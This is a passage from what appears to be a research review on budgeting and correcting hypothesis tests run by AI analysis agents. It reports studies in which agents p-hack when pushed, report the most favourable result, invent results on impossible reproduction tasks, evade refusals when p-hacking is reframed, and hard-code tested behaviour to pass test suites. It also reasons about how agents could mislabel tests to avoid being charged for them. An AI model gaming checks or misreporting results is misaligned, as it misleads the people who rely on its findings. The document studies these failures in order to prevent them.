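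The harness could also have restricted the outputs. Call 5 would name only the outcome with the largest gap, call 6 would pool the arms, and calls 7 to 10 would each return "significant" or "not significant". That would leave 288 possible histories, or 8.2 bits. If the agent could report only the result of call 11, the threshold for that call would be 0.00017 and its power 17%. The agent would also have been less likely to notice the coding error in call 8, because a one-word verdict would not show that anything was wrong with the data.

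## Charging by stated purpose, and how agents respond to the rule

Under a purpose rule, a call counts as a test and uses up budget if the agent made it to serve a claim, but not if the agent made it for debugging or description, whatever the call prints. The coding error in call 8 of the worked log shows the rule's appeal, because the agent can look at anything it needs to find the mistake without using up budget.

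### Exploration and confirmation

Statisticians already sort analyses by stated purpose. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025), which concerns studies that compare statistical methods, reserves "confirmatory" for research with a detailed protocol, including hypotheses and an analysis plan, written before the study begins. Exploratory research may have no stated hypothesis and often relies on descriptive statistics. Using a hypothesis test doesn't by itself make a study confirmatory. Under the purpose rule, then, a t-test doesn't always count as a hypothesis test, and a plot can count as one if a claim depends on it.

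*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a form on which researchers declare which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory. For the confirmatory ones, they also name the outcome, the test and the decision rule, such as a significance threshold or a minimum effect. They report exploratory results only as hypotheses for later work. A similar rule could apply to an agent with a testing budget, so that exploring uses none of the budget but the agent can't call anything it finds that way significant.

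Charging by stated purpose protects the reader only if the confirmatory test uses data that the exploration didn't touch. Otherwise an agent can honestly label call 5 as description, honestly label a test of the outcome with the largest gap as confirmatory, and be charged for only one test. The preregistration template addresses a similar problem with prompts. A researcher who tried fifteen versions before registering one may have kept the version that gave the expected result, so the template covers the history of the development work as well as the plan.

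### Purposes settled after the result

Code doesn't show why an agent ran it. The same line fits a regression whether the agent wants to check that the variables loaded correctly or to report the coefficient. The agent may not have decided on a purpose when it runs the line. It can then call the regression a model check if $p=0.6$ and a finding if $p=0.01$. If an agent does this with six unrelated outcomes and there are no real effects, it has a 26% chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level. It can still truthfully say that only one of its analyses supports a claim.

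The worked log records no purposes, so an auditor would have to supply them. Four readings are defensible.

| Reading of the purposes | Calls charged | Count | Bonferroni threshold for call 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the test behind the reported claim | 11 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Main analyses, with the repair and the variants as checks | 7, 8, 11 | 3 | 0.017 |
| Main analyses and variants, with only the repair free | 7, 8, 10 to 12 | 5 | 0.01 |
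| Every call that helped to find something to report | 5 to 12 | 8 | 0.0063 |

The last reading fits best because the user asked for any compelling finding and the agent had none in mind when it opened the data. This reading charges the same eight calls as the rule based on revealing the outcome, but that rule doesn't require anyone to guess at motives. The two rules differ only when the agent had a specific claim before it looked, and applying the purpose rule then requires a record of that claim.

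### Meta's experiment-analysis agent

Meta has such a record for its product experiments. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff retrieve and diagnose the results of A/B tests, randomised trials of changes to a product. The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, and fixed code calculates every number in the tables and figures. People decide whether to launch the change.

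An agent may query any data while debugging. In one case a metric behaved oddly, and the agent queried the source tables to find when the inconsistency began. Within ten minutes it found that the system counted the metric twice on days when experiment versions rotated. Without the agent, the investigation would have stayed open for a day. A broad rule would have charged for each query, even though the purpose was to repair a metric that several later decisions might use.

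Launch decisions, by contrast, should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration the team fixed before the experiment began. This makes the purpose rule much easier to apply than in the worked log, because an auditor can check whether the team had named the metric behind a launch in advance without having to work out what each query was for.

Daley and colleagues added audits because the agent was too obliging. In a number of sessions it recommended dropping readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked it for any seven-day period with a significant result, or for a reason to exclude a particular date, and it occasionally complied. Such requests can make false positives much more likely. A 28-day experiment contains 22 seven-day periods. If the change does nothing and the days are independent, the four periods that don't overlap alone give an 18.5% chance of a significant result,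 and the other 18 raise it further. Dropping the worst day from a 14-day experiment raises the chance of a spurious improvement from 2.5% to about 6%.

The audits examine finished sessions for three things:

- searches across metrics or time windows for a significant result
- exclusions added after the results were in
- extensions of a running experiment after someone had seen its results

Daley and colleagues measure what people use the agent for (45% of requests simply fetch results) and find that a fixed template makes repeated reports more alike. They give no figures for the audits, so we don't know how many sessions were covered or flagged, how often the audits missed a search or wrongly flagged a session, or whether fewer useless changes reached users afterwards. The paper is therefore good evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary commercial use and that a large company found the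 purpose rule workable, but not that the rule controls false positives. An audit after the session also comes too late to stop anyone from seeing the favourable week.

### Declaring the purpose before the call

One way to keep purposes from shifting is to have the agent write them down first. The nearest working system is the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built it for an agent that studies which crystal structure a fixed model of atomic forces prefers for each compound in a family, and why. The agent handles its hypotheses through a registry:

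1. It proposes a hypothesis, with an observable prediction and a probability that the hypothesis is true.
2. It runs whatever calculations it likes with its ordinary tools.
3. It attaches a result to the hypothesis as evidence and states a new probability. For calculations and analyses, the new probability counts only if the agent certifies that the result is trustworthy.
4. It may mark the hypothesis as supported at a probability of 0.8 or more, or refuted at 0.2 or less.

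The registry is append-only, and each entry is cryptographically chained to the one before, so nobody can change a prediction undetected after the result arrives. A significance budget could use the same chaining to prove that an agent declared a test before computing its p-value.

But the agent declares hypotheses, not the purpose of each call, and it decides after a calculation whether to attach the result. A budget that charged only for attached evidence would miss every calculation whose result the agent didn't attach. In one run with GPT-4.1, an older model, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any hypothesis, so the budget would have charged for no tests. The agent also certifies its own evidence, and every hypothesis that it initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have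 been right to be confident in these hypotheses, or may not have tested them severely enough. They suggest replacing self-certification with programmed checks or an independent auditor.

To charge properly, the harness would have to collect the agent's declaration before running its code, and refuse to run undeclared code that accesses the outcomes. Even then, the agent writes the list that determines how much it is charged, much as users of AWARE could delete hypotheses from theirs. The declaration may also be dishonest, since Gunsilius and colleagues found agents that selected strongly while claiming not to.

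Plans also fall short without any bad intent, because analysts do more than they planned. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, test in 20 separate runs each whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code's written plans implied about 20 statistical models per run, but it fitted about 53, and every run exceeded its plan. Codex matched its plans on average, but individual runs ranged from two models to 58. The human teams who had analysed the same data fitted 1.8 times as many models as they had planned.

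Most of the surplus is probably robustness checks, which refit a model with some choice changed to see whether the result survives. They are run to evaluate the claim, so a strict purpose rule should count them as tests, yet an agent can sincerely describe each one as a check. Counting 53 tests instead of 20 lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0025 to 0.0009. A workable compromise is to leave a robustness check uncounted as long as it can only weaken the claim. If the agent may report the check in place of the original analysis, it is another attempt and should count the same as the original.

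### Having a second model label the log

The alternative is to let the agent work undisturbed and have another model label each call afterwards. The auditor built by Luo and colleagues does something similar to detect selective reporting in machine-learning research. It receives the task, the finished paper, and the code and output of every configuration the agent tried. It checks whether the reported test score is much higher than the training and validation scores, whether the paper explains the gap, and whether the agent reported only the run with the best test score. It then outputs a yes-or-no verdict on selective reporting and cites its evidence.

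Nobody seems to have published an accuracy figure for labelling the purpose of single tool calls. The closest available figure is the auditor's 74% accuracy with logs and code, which is for one verdict per run over several kinds of flaw. Takahara and Mizoguchi used GPT-5.5 to classify the free-text steps in their agents' logs as proposals, tests, evidence and so on, but did not report how often it was right. They counted every call to a computational tool as a test by definition. On that coding, 83% of the classified steps of an agent without the registry were tests. A category for debugging would presumably have lowered that share.

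A wrong label does more damage on some calls than on others. In the worked log, six calls print a p-value for the treatment, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083. If a labeller mistook calls 9 and 12 for debugging, the threshold would rise to 0.0125, and the false positive rate over all six could reach at most 7.5%. If the budget instead charges for comparisons and the labeller mistakes call 5, a table of 18 outcomes, for description, seven of the 25 comparisons remain and the threshold becomes 0.0071. If the 18 outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one meets that threshold is 12%. Mislabelling one table can therefore do more damage than mislabelling several reruns, and tables are the easiest calls to mistake for description.

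Having a separate model label the calls is still more promising than asking the agent to label its own. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) found that models can identify violations of research integrity when asked directly, but don't always refuse to help with the same requests. A model whose only job is to judge is better placed to use that ability. The paper also found that changing how a request is presented can change a model's behaviour. An agent's comments in its code ("sanity check before the main analysis") could sway a labeller in the same way, so removing them before labelling would help. Hiding the outputs would also help, since a call that returned $p=0.01$ looks more like a test than the same call with $p=0.6$. People could then label a sample of calls to measure how often the model agrees with them.

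### The rule as an incentive

So far the agent's calls have been given, and the rule has only had to count them. An agent that knows the rule, or that developers train under it, may make different calls. The argument that it will move its search to free calls has four premises:

1. The agent earns its reward by reporting a significant finding.
2. Each charge lowers the threshold for later tests, which makes a finding less likely.
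3. Some free calls reveal almost as much as a test about which analysis would succeed.
4. The agent, or its training, can respond to the difference in price.

In the worked log, the agent has a very strong incentive to avoid charges. If there are no real effects and the outcomes are independent, running 18 t-tests charged under Bonferroni gives about a 5% chance of a finding, while reading call 5 without charge and then testing the largest gap gives a 60% chance. The agent has to replace t-tests with tables to get this advantage under a narrow rule, but under a purpose rule it can run the t-tests and describe them as debugging.

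The fourth premise can hold even if the agent isn't scheming. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a reward, so if runs with many tables and few tests end in findings more often, training will favour tables. Hiding the charges from the agent during a run wouldn't prevent this.

A rule that charges for every look avoids this substitution but, like any rule that overcharges, gives the agent a reason to skip checks. The first two premises still apply, and the argument needs two more: a data check can't produce a finding but can invalidate one by exposing an error, and nobody penalises an error that goes unnoticed. For a test with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05, one charged check halves the threshold and reduces power to 71%. A check that would catch a serious error 5% of the time is then worthwhile to the agent only if the penalty for reporting such an error is at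 least about 1.8 times the reward for a finding.

Both arguments depend on the reward for significant findings. An agent that earned as much for a sound null result would have little reason to hide its search or skip its checks. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) shows how to write contracts, based on sequences of e-values, that deter agents whose true effect is null from taking part. An e-value averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so if payment is proportional to the e-value, the entry fee can be set above the average payment under the null, and an agent with nothing to find then expects to lose money. The work is purely theoretical, and free looks would undermine these contracts as they undermine POPPER.

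### What agents do with other budgets

No published experiment seems to have charged AI agents for hypothesis tests and recorded how their calls changed. A simple experiment would give the same agents data with no real effects under a narrow, a broad and a purpose rule, tell them the charges, and count their tables, tests, checks and false findings. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that do AI research, already charges for computing resources, though not for the risk of false positives. Every call to a service reports its cost, the agent can check its balance at any time, and paid operations stop when the money runs out.

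Experiments that give agents a budget for collecting data suggest that they do not spend it carefully. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), an agent buys experiments to work out which factors cause an effect. A budget 125 times larger raised the share of exactly right answers from 17% to 78%, but hardly improved the way the agent experimented. It ran controlled experiments, which vary one factor and hold the others fixed, only at the largest budget, and then in only 15% of episodes. Its typical mistake changed from never testing a factor to testing it without controls. A cap on how much the agent could buy at once did make it test properly.

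*DrugTargetWorld* (2026) has agents look for drug targets in a simulated medical database. It gave them money for laboratory experiments in 360 episodes, but they received at least one experiment in only 143. The leading agents, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, spent 93% and 95% of an expanded $2 million budget, but their scores didn't detectably change.

These results weaken the fourth premise for agents new to a budget, since many of them barely responded to it. They provide little evidence about agents trained under one. Running out of money for experiments also differs from facing a stricter threshold, which the agent notices only when a p-value such as 0.02 fails to meet it. The effect of the purchase cap suggests that limiting what one call may do, for example to one registered comparison, could shape behaviour more than prices do.

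### Agents under pressure to confirm

The evidence is better for the part of the argument about searching for a wanted result, which *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested directly. Coding agents refused plain requests to p-hack, but a request that presented the search as legitimate analysis could get past the refusal. This finding matters most for the purpose rule, because that rule also makes the charge depend on how the analysis is described.

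*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) found a related weakness in agents that rerun the code behind published papers. The researchers gave the agents the original paper and told them to prefer results close to those it reported. Overall accuracy held steady for Claude Code and rose from 62% to 74% for Codex, which gave up less often. But some tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. On those tasks, accuracy fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. The agents filled the gaps with plausible results that drew on numbers in the paper.

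Alizadeh and colleagues, in their study of immigration and social policy, separate the search from the conclusion. In one condition, they told the agents to choose the results closest to the hypothesis from among defensible analyses.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
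| Average share of estimates significant in its favour | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's conclusions reversed while its estimates barely moved. The main difference was in how often its conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, such as requiring four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Half did so under neutral instructions, compared with two of 20 under confirmatory instructions. Of the 12 confirmatory runs whose plans had no rule, at least ten found support. One run that did state a rule introduced it after the fact, counting 16 of 18 effects in the right direction as support regardless of significance.

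No budget for tool calls would have caught this, because the decisive step was a sentence in the conclusion. A declared purpose has to include the decision rule, as the preregistration template requires, or the agent can have every test charged to its budget and still choose its verdict freely. Merely telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support had little effect on estimates or verdicts. Miao and colleagues found that agents with opposing beliefs reached diverging results, but those agents had to choose one of 100 models to report, which gives a belief more opportunity to affect the result.

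An agent can also get the result it wants just by searching among defensible analyses. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals, and restricted both to defensible choices. The agent told to link higher vitamin D to less depression reported $p=0.0006$, and the one told to find no link reported $p=0.855$. Each could have declared one confirmatory analysis and had only that one counted as a test.

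Agents don't always favor exciting results. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read all the code and raw model output behind two papers produced by agents and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to strengthen their case. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results. Sub-agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. Two papers are a small sample, but they show that the first premise, a reward for positive findings, isn't true of every setting.

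### Checks that no longer count

The other half of the incentive argument, that agents will neglect checks, has indirect support from software development. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. They scored each result with 222 tests, run on a small demonstration program that used the library. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189. Of the twelve runs in which the agents could run the tests and see which failed, eleven passed 221 or 222.

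In seven of the eleven, at least part of the required library was missing or unused because the agent had written the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration program. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling library code. In one run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, but in a run that used its library, the same change made 12 of them fail. The twelfth agent never ran the tests, but it delivered a real library and passed 161 of them.

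Access to the tests also led agents to drop their own checks. Claude wrote ten or eleven test files of its own in each run without access, and none in its six runs with access. It dropped these checks even though it was not charged for them. An agent with 222 ready-made tests has less need to write more, but a data analyst's check for miscoded earnings has no such replacement, and a broad rule would charge for it too. Instructions helped only partly. When the prompt described the tests as an aid and not the goal, all three Claude runs kept a working library, but both GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests bypassed their libraries.

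## Correcting results without counting calls

All the rules so far require someone to sort the calls in the agent's log. Evaluating only the final result could avoid this step. One way is to rerun the agent on altered data and measure how strongly its choice of analysis depends on what it finds. Another is to test its claim on data that none of its calls accessed.

### Replaying the agent

Suppose an agent reports an effect on women's earnings with $p=0.01$. If it would have reported that analysis whatever the data showed, the p-value is correct, however many plots the agent looked at first. If it reports that analysis only when the result is significant, the p-value means very little. These two agents could leave the same log, but they would behave differently on new data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this difference to correct the p-value:

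1. Run the agent once on the full data. It reports an analysis with p-value $u$ and the code that computes it.
2. Draw random subsamples of the participants and run that code on each one. Call a subsample favourable if its p-value is $u$ or less.
3. Start a fresh copy of the agent, with the original instructions, on a number of favourable subsamples and a number of the others.
4. Once each copy has settled on an analysis, ask it whether that analysis has the same statistical model and null hypothesis as the original.
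5. Let $a_1$ be the share of copies that chose the original analysis on favourable subsamples, and $a_0$ the share that chose it on the others. The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, a new data set has probability $u$ of giving a p-value this low. The numerator is therefore the chance that the p-value is this low and the agent picks this analysis, and the denominator is the chance that the agent picks this analysis. If $a_1=a_0$, the correction doesn't change the p-value. The selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by $u$.

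For example, suppose call 11 of the worked log gives $p=0.01$, and the copies choose the same t-test on 20 of 100 favourable subsamples and 2 of 100 others. The corrected p-value is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.20}{0.01\times0.20+0.99\times0.02}\approx0.092 ,$$

so the multiplier is about 9 and the result is no longer significant. Nobody had to decide whether the table in call 5 or the box plot in call 6 was a test.

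The method also gives the same result as counting when the right count is known. If an agent always tests the largest of 18 unrelated gaps and gets $p=0.03$, it would choose that outcome on 78% of favourable null data sets and 3.3% of the others. The formula then gives 0.42, the same as correcting for 18 comparisons.

The subsamples have to look like real data to the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues draw them without replacement, because a sample with duplicated participants might change the agent's behaviour. In early trials, agents spent time trying to explain why the codebook gave the wrong sample size, so the researchers now update the codebook too.

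### Results on data with no effects

The main test used the job-training simulation that the worked log is based on. When asked for a compelling finding, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant one on 54% of data sets with no real effects, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%. Gunsilius and colleagues then applied the correction to Luna's results. Because the number of replays is limited, they count a finding as significant only if the upper 95% confidence limit for its corrected p-value is below 0.05.

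| Data with no real effect | Significant as reported | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated job-training trial, 99 data sets | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Data from three published studies with a placebo treatment, 102 data sets | 97.1% | 5.9% |

In the simulated trial, copies of Luna chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. The median multiplier was 19. With the correction, there were five false positives in 99 data sets, which is consistent with an error rate of 5% but also with one of 10%. The experiment therefore shows that the correction removes most of the problem, but it doesn't establish the exact error rate.

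A smaller experiment had a known right answer. Luna received a menu of 108 regressions and an instruction, imitating pressure from a client, to report a named regression if its estimate was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative. The named regression had a p-value of 0.026. Luna's copies chose it on 198 of 200 favourable subsamples and 9 of 200 others, which raised the p-value to 0.366. The right answer, calculated by applying the rule to 20,000 subsamples, was 0.350. When Luna was told to report the named regression regardless of its estimate, the p-value stayed at 0.026.

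### What the correction costs

To measure power, Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect of training on employment at twelve months.

| True effect on employment | Test fixed in advance | Agent's chosen analysis, run on new data | Agent's result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

Some of the lost power comes from the agent's choices, not the correction. In 12 of 99 data sets with the smaller effect, Luna picked an outcome that training did not affect. The power experiment also used only 240 replays per result. With that many, the test had a false positive rate of just 2.0% on null data, so more replays would probably recover some power.

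Counting calls could easily reduce power more. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 level has about 42% power after a Bonferroni correction for 18 outcomes. The comparison with 49.5% is rough because the employment effect in the simulation also spread to hours, earnings and training enrolment, so the agent had more than one real effect to find.

The other drawback is the amount of computing required. Achieving the 5.1% error rate took 640 replays for each p-value. At $1.68 per run, which is what Miao and colleagues paid for their agents on a different task, checking one result would cost about $1,100. Running the reported code is much faster than replaying the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run.

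### A "breadth check" on immigration data

An application to real data shows why the agent's own account of its search is a poor basis for correcting its results. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. A fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare, to open a policy brief.

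Luna ran the same regression on six welfare questions. After the first, it wrote in its log that running the others was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then reported the result for the question about government responsibility for the unemployed, because that had "the clearest negative estimate". Support was lower in countries with more immigrants ($p=0.0123$).

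The researchers replayed Luna 1,000 times, each time on 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of the 500 others, so its choice depended on the results. The multiplier was 2.42 and the corrected p-value was 0.0299. The upper confidence limit was also below 0.05, so the finding remained significant at the 0.05 level after correction.

Under a purpose rule that accepted the phrase "breadth check", only one test would have counted, and the p-value would have stayed at 0.0123. A Bonferroni correction for all six regressions would have raised it to 0.074. The replay result lies between these two values because Luna's choice depended only partly on significance.

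Looking at many results doesn't always lead to selection. In another application, agents analysed a well-known survey of fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked at about 30 results and declined to lead with the most significant one because, it said, this would exaggerate the evidence. Its multiplier was almost exactly 1, so the replay method made almost no correction for the 30 results. Sonnet mentioned the original paper in 18.7% of its logs, so it may have recognised the data, but its multiplier was still only 1.01 after the researchers disguised the data. Sonnet was less restrained in the simulated job-training trial, where it reported a false finding on 74% of data sets.

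### Why agents' own corrections fail

Agents often correct for multiple tests without being asked. On the simulated null data, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings, for a median of 312 to 378 tests by their own count. Luna corrected 58% of its findings. But Gunsilius and colleagues found that the agents never submitted the corrected p-value as their headline result. The agents gave the corrected figure in the opening of their written reports for only 7% to 25% of significant findings.

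Reporting the corrected figure more prominently wouldn't solve the problem, because the agents count only the tests they happened to run. Suppose an agent tests up to 18 unrelated outcomes one at a time, divides 0.05 by the number of tests so far, and stops at the first result that passes. Its report will contain an apparently proper Bonferroni correction. But if there are no real effects, it still has a 16% chance of a false positive, because the correction leaves out the tests it would have run if it hadn't stopped.

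Sol's counts of its own tests were unstable on the minimum-wage data. It counted 26 regressions and corrected for them with Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests. Although correcting for the 26 regressions made the result nonsignificant, that list was still too short to guarantee an error rate, because it omitted analyses Sol would have reported on other data. A valid list would have to cover every analysis the agent might report, and the replays alone produced 129. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

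The same objection applies to the 25 comparisons in the worked log, since the agent would have made different comparisons if the data had been different. Fixing a list of permitted tests in advance avoids the problem, but the correction must then account for tests that the agent would never have reported.

Inconsistent corrections also lose real findings. Gunsilius and colleagues examined 49 data sets that had a moderate true effect and for which Sol reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of these runs and for none in the other nine. Its corrections kept 30 of the 49 findings, while a correction based on how Sol selected that analysis kept 39.

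### What the replay method assumes

Like a budget for one run, the method assumes that the instructions don't depend on the data. Replaying the final prompt also can't detect that a user ran the agent three times and kept the best result.

The agent's selection must also be stable, meaning that the multiplier is about the same on small subsamples as on the full data. This can fail when a real effect on one outcome draws the agent's attention away from another. A gap of three standard errors among 2,000 people shrinks to about one among 200, so the copies may miss the effect that the original agent found. More replays don't fix this, because they only measure the small-sample behaviour more precisely.

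There must be enough matches to estimate the two shares. In 19 of the 99 simulated data sets, no copy chose the original analysis on any subsample, in which case the method treats the result as not significant. A very open request makes a complete lack of matches more likely. The subsamples must also consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, so the method can't be used on time series.

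Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the code does what the agent says and that the agent describes and matches analyses correctly. They call this assumption "trust your agent". They further assume that each analysis has a fixed way of computing its p-value. Call 12 of the worked log breaks that assumption because it changes only the standard errors.

Matching still requires someone to decide when two analyses are the same, although this is easier than deciding what every call in a log was for. Suppose an agent always reports women's earnings, but chooses between earnings and log earnings by picking whichever has the lower p-value. With the correlation of 0.9 assumed earlier, its false positive rate is 7.0%. Treating the two versions as different analyses gives the right multiplier, 1.4, but if both count as "women's earnings", every copy matches and the multiplier is 1.

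Finally, the method corrects one reported result at a time. A user who gets ten results from ten questions still has a family of ten corrected p-values.

### Comparing a result with other possible analyses

Miao and colleagues also rerun agents, but they keep the data fixed and vary the instructions. Agents with opposing beliefs, and others with no assigned belief, analyse the same data and log every model they fit. The m-value of a reported result is then

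$$m=2\min\{P(T\le t_0),\;P(T\ge t_0)\},$$

where $t_0$ is the reported test statistic and $T$ is the statistic from an analysis drawn at random from the logs. A small m-value means that few other analyses gave a result so extreme.

For the immigration question, the reference set contained 4,392 analyses that had passed review by another AI, and it cost about $100 to build. The middle 95% of their test statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly negative or a significantly positive conclusion. Miao and colleagues then looked up 897 results that human research teams had reported on this question. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random from the reference set.

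The m-value doesn't correct a p-value, because it doesn't measure how the result would vary with different data. If the trained women in the worked log earned more by chance, most reasonable regressions would show a gap, and the reported one would look typical. In the think-tank example, Luna's result had an m-value of 0.23 even though replays detected selection. The m-value also depends on which agents contribute to the reference set. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend fixing and reporting the whole protocol, though rebuilding the set with a different model changed few classifications.

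Newer models may also be harder to steer with assigned beliefs. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original study, and got a similar result: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect in the direction of its assigned belief. The newer models' results weaken the earlier evidence that an agent's beliefs shape how it responds to intermediate results. But newer models can still select which results to report. GPT-6-Luna reported false findings on 97 of 99 data sets when asked for something compelling.

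### Free exploration, then a test on held-out data

A simpler way to leave the exploratory calls uncounted is to hold out data. The agent explores the data from some participants and writes down one complete test, which the harness runs on the rest. As in Sargsyan's system, the p-value is valid however the agent chose the test, as long as a sandbox keeps the agent out of the held-out file. If the agent in the worked log had explored only 1,000 participants, none of the twelve calls would have counted, and the final t-test on the other 1,000 would have had a threshold of 0.05.

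The drawback of testing on held-out data is a smaller sample. The table shows the power on the held-out part, with 0.05 divided equally among the planned checks, for a test that would have 80% power at 0.05 on all 2,000 participants.

| Participants held out | One check | Two checks | Five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29% | 20% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 40% | 28% |
| 1,500 | 68% | 57% | 44% |

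Holding out half the participants for one check gives 51% power, compared with 39% for using all the data and correcting for a budget of 25 comparisons. With two checks, that advantage almost disappears. Holding out 1,500 participants gives even higher power in the table, but it leaves only 500 for exploration. That makes the agent more likely to choose the wrong claim to test, a risk the table doesn't include.

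Zhao and colleagues consider a stricter procedure, in which a finding must be significant in both halves of the data. In their example, a test has 99% power on the full data and 87% on each half, so it detects a real effect in both halves only 76% of the time. The chance of a false positive falls to $0.05^2$, or 0.0025. But a single test on the full data at a threshold of 0.0025 would have the same chance of a false positive and about 87% power, so splitting the data loses power.

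### The second look at held-out data

Zhao and colleagues' main objection is that held-out data don't remove the need to count. Even with the strict procedure, testing 25 independent hypotheses with no real effects has a 6% chance of producing at least one false positive. If each hypothesis had to pass only on the held-out half at 0.05, the chance would be 72%.

Counting matters once the agent makes a second check. Suppose the test of women's earnings gives $p=0.08$ on the held-out participants, and the agent takes logs of earnings and tries again. If the harness returns only "significant" or "not significant", the agent has run two formal tests, and a narrow rule is right to correct for two, because the agent has seen nothing else about the held-out data that could guide its choice.

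If the harness instead returns a full regression table with results by site, the agent can see which site happens to have the largest gap and test that next. The held-out data have become exploration data, and all the questions about call 5 apply again. Thresholdout and REUSE address this by limiting what each answer reveals.

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tried free search followed by a final check. Claude Code, which could edit only one script, looked for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A fixed program scored each version on data up to 2016, and a log recorded every attempt. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the search ended. The table gives each final method's forecast error divided by the error of a simple average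 of the forecasts, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Run | Attempts | Relative error on search data | Relative error on later data | p-value on later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 0.85 |

Two of the three methods still beat the simple average on later data, though by less. The third did worse than the average, so the check exposed a method that looked good only on the search data, and nobody had to classify the 661 attempts. But none of the improvements on later data is statistically significant, and with only 36 quarters, the test has little power. Shin describes the protocol as one that "disciplines search, not inference".

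Even this check raises a small counting problem. Besides the three final methods, Shin scored two intermediate versions from each run, then scored everything again without 2020. The smallest of the resulting 18 p-values for the agent's methods is 0.087, but a significant one would have needed a correction for the number of tests. Shin also warns that the model's training data may include events from the later period.

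### Freezing the claim before each check

A stricter protocol also specifies what happens after a failed check. Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, considers searches that repeatedly propose a new model to replace the current one. Each proposal must be final before anyone opens the data used to decide whether to accept it. Any relevant change after that makes it a new candidate, which needs fresh evidence and counts as another test.

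Guo simulated what happens without the freeze. Each candidate fell just short of a real improvement, so adopting it would always be a mistake. When the search fixed its candidate first, the candidate passed the check in 0.052% of trials. When the search used the results of 64 variants both to choose the best one and to approve it, the rate rose to 3.8%. Choosing the best variant the same way but testing it on fresh data lowered the rate to 0.063%. Using results to choose a candidate was therefore harmless as long as the decision to adopt it was based on different data.

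Candidates still need to be counted even when each one is tested on fresh data. In another simulation with no real improvements, Guo gave every candidate its own evidence but didn't correct for the number of candidates. By step 500, 99.9% of runs had adopted at least one false improvement. An error rate of 1.4% per check is enough to produce that figure. Guo therefore adds a LORD-like budget for e-values, which makes each candidate's threshold depend on how many came before it.

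Power depended heavily on the budget formula. When Guo applied four formulas to the same evidence over 500 candidates, power ranged from 42% to 89%, while the false discovery rate stayed below 0.1% with every formula. These searches were simulated without language-model agents, so they test the statistical procedure but not whether an agent would follow it.

Under Guo's rule, if the agent in the job-training trial found a coding error like the one in call 8 after reading the held-out result, the corrected analysis would be a second test and would need new participants. Dividing 1,000 held-out participants into two batches of 500 in case this happened would leave each test with about 20% power.
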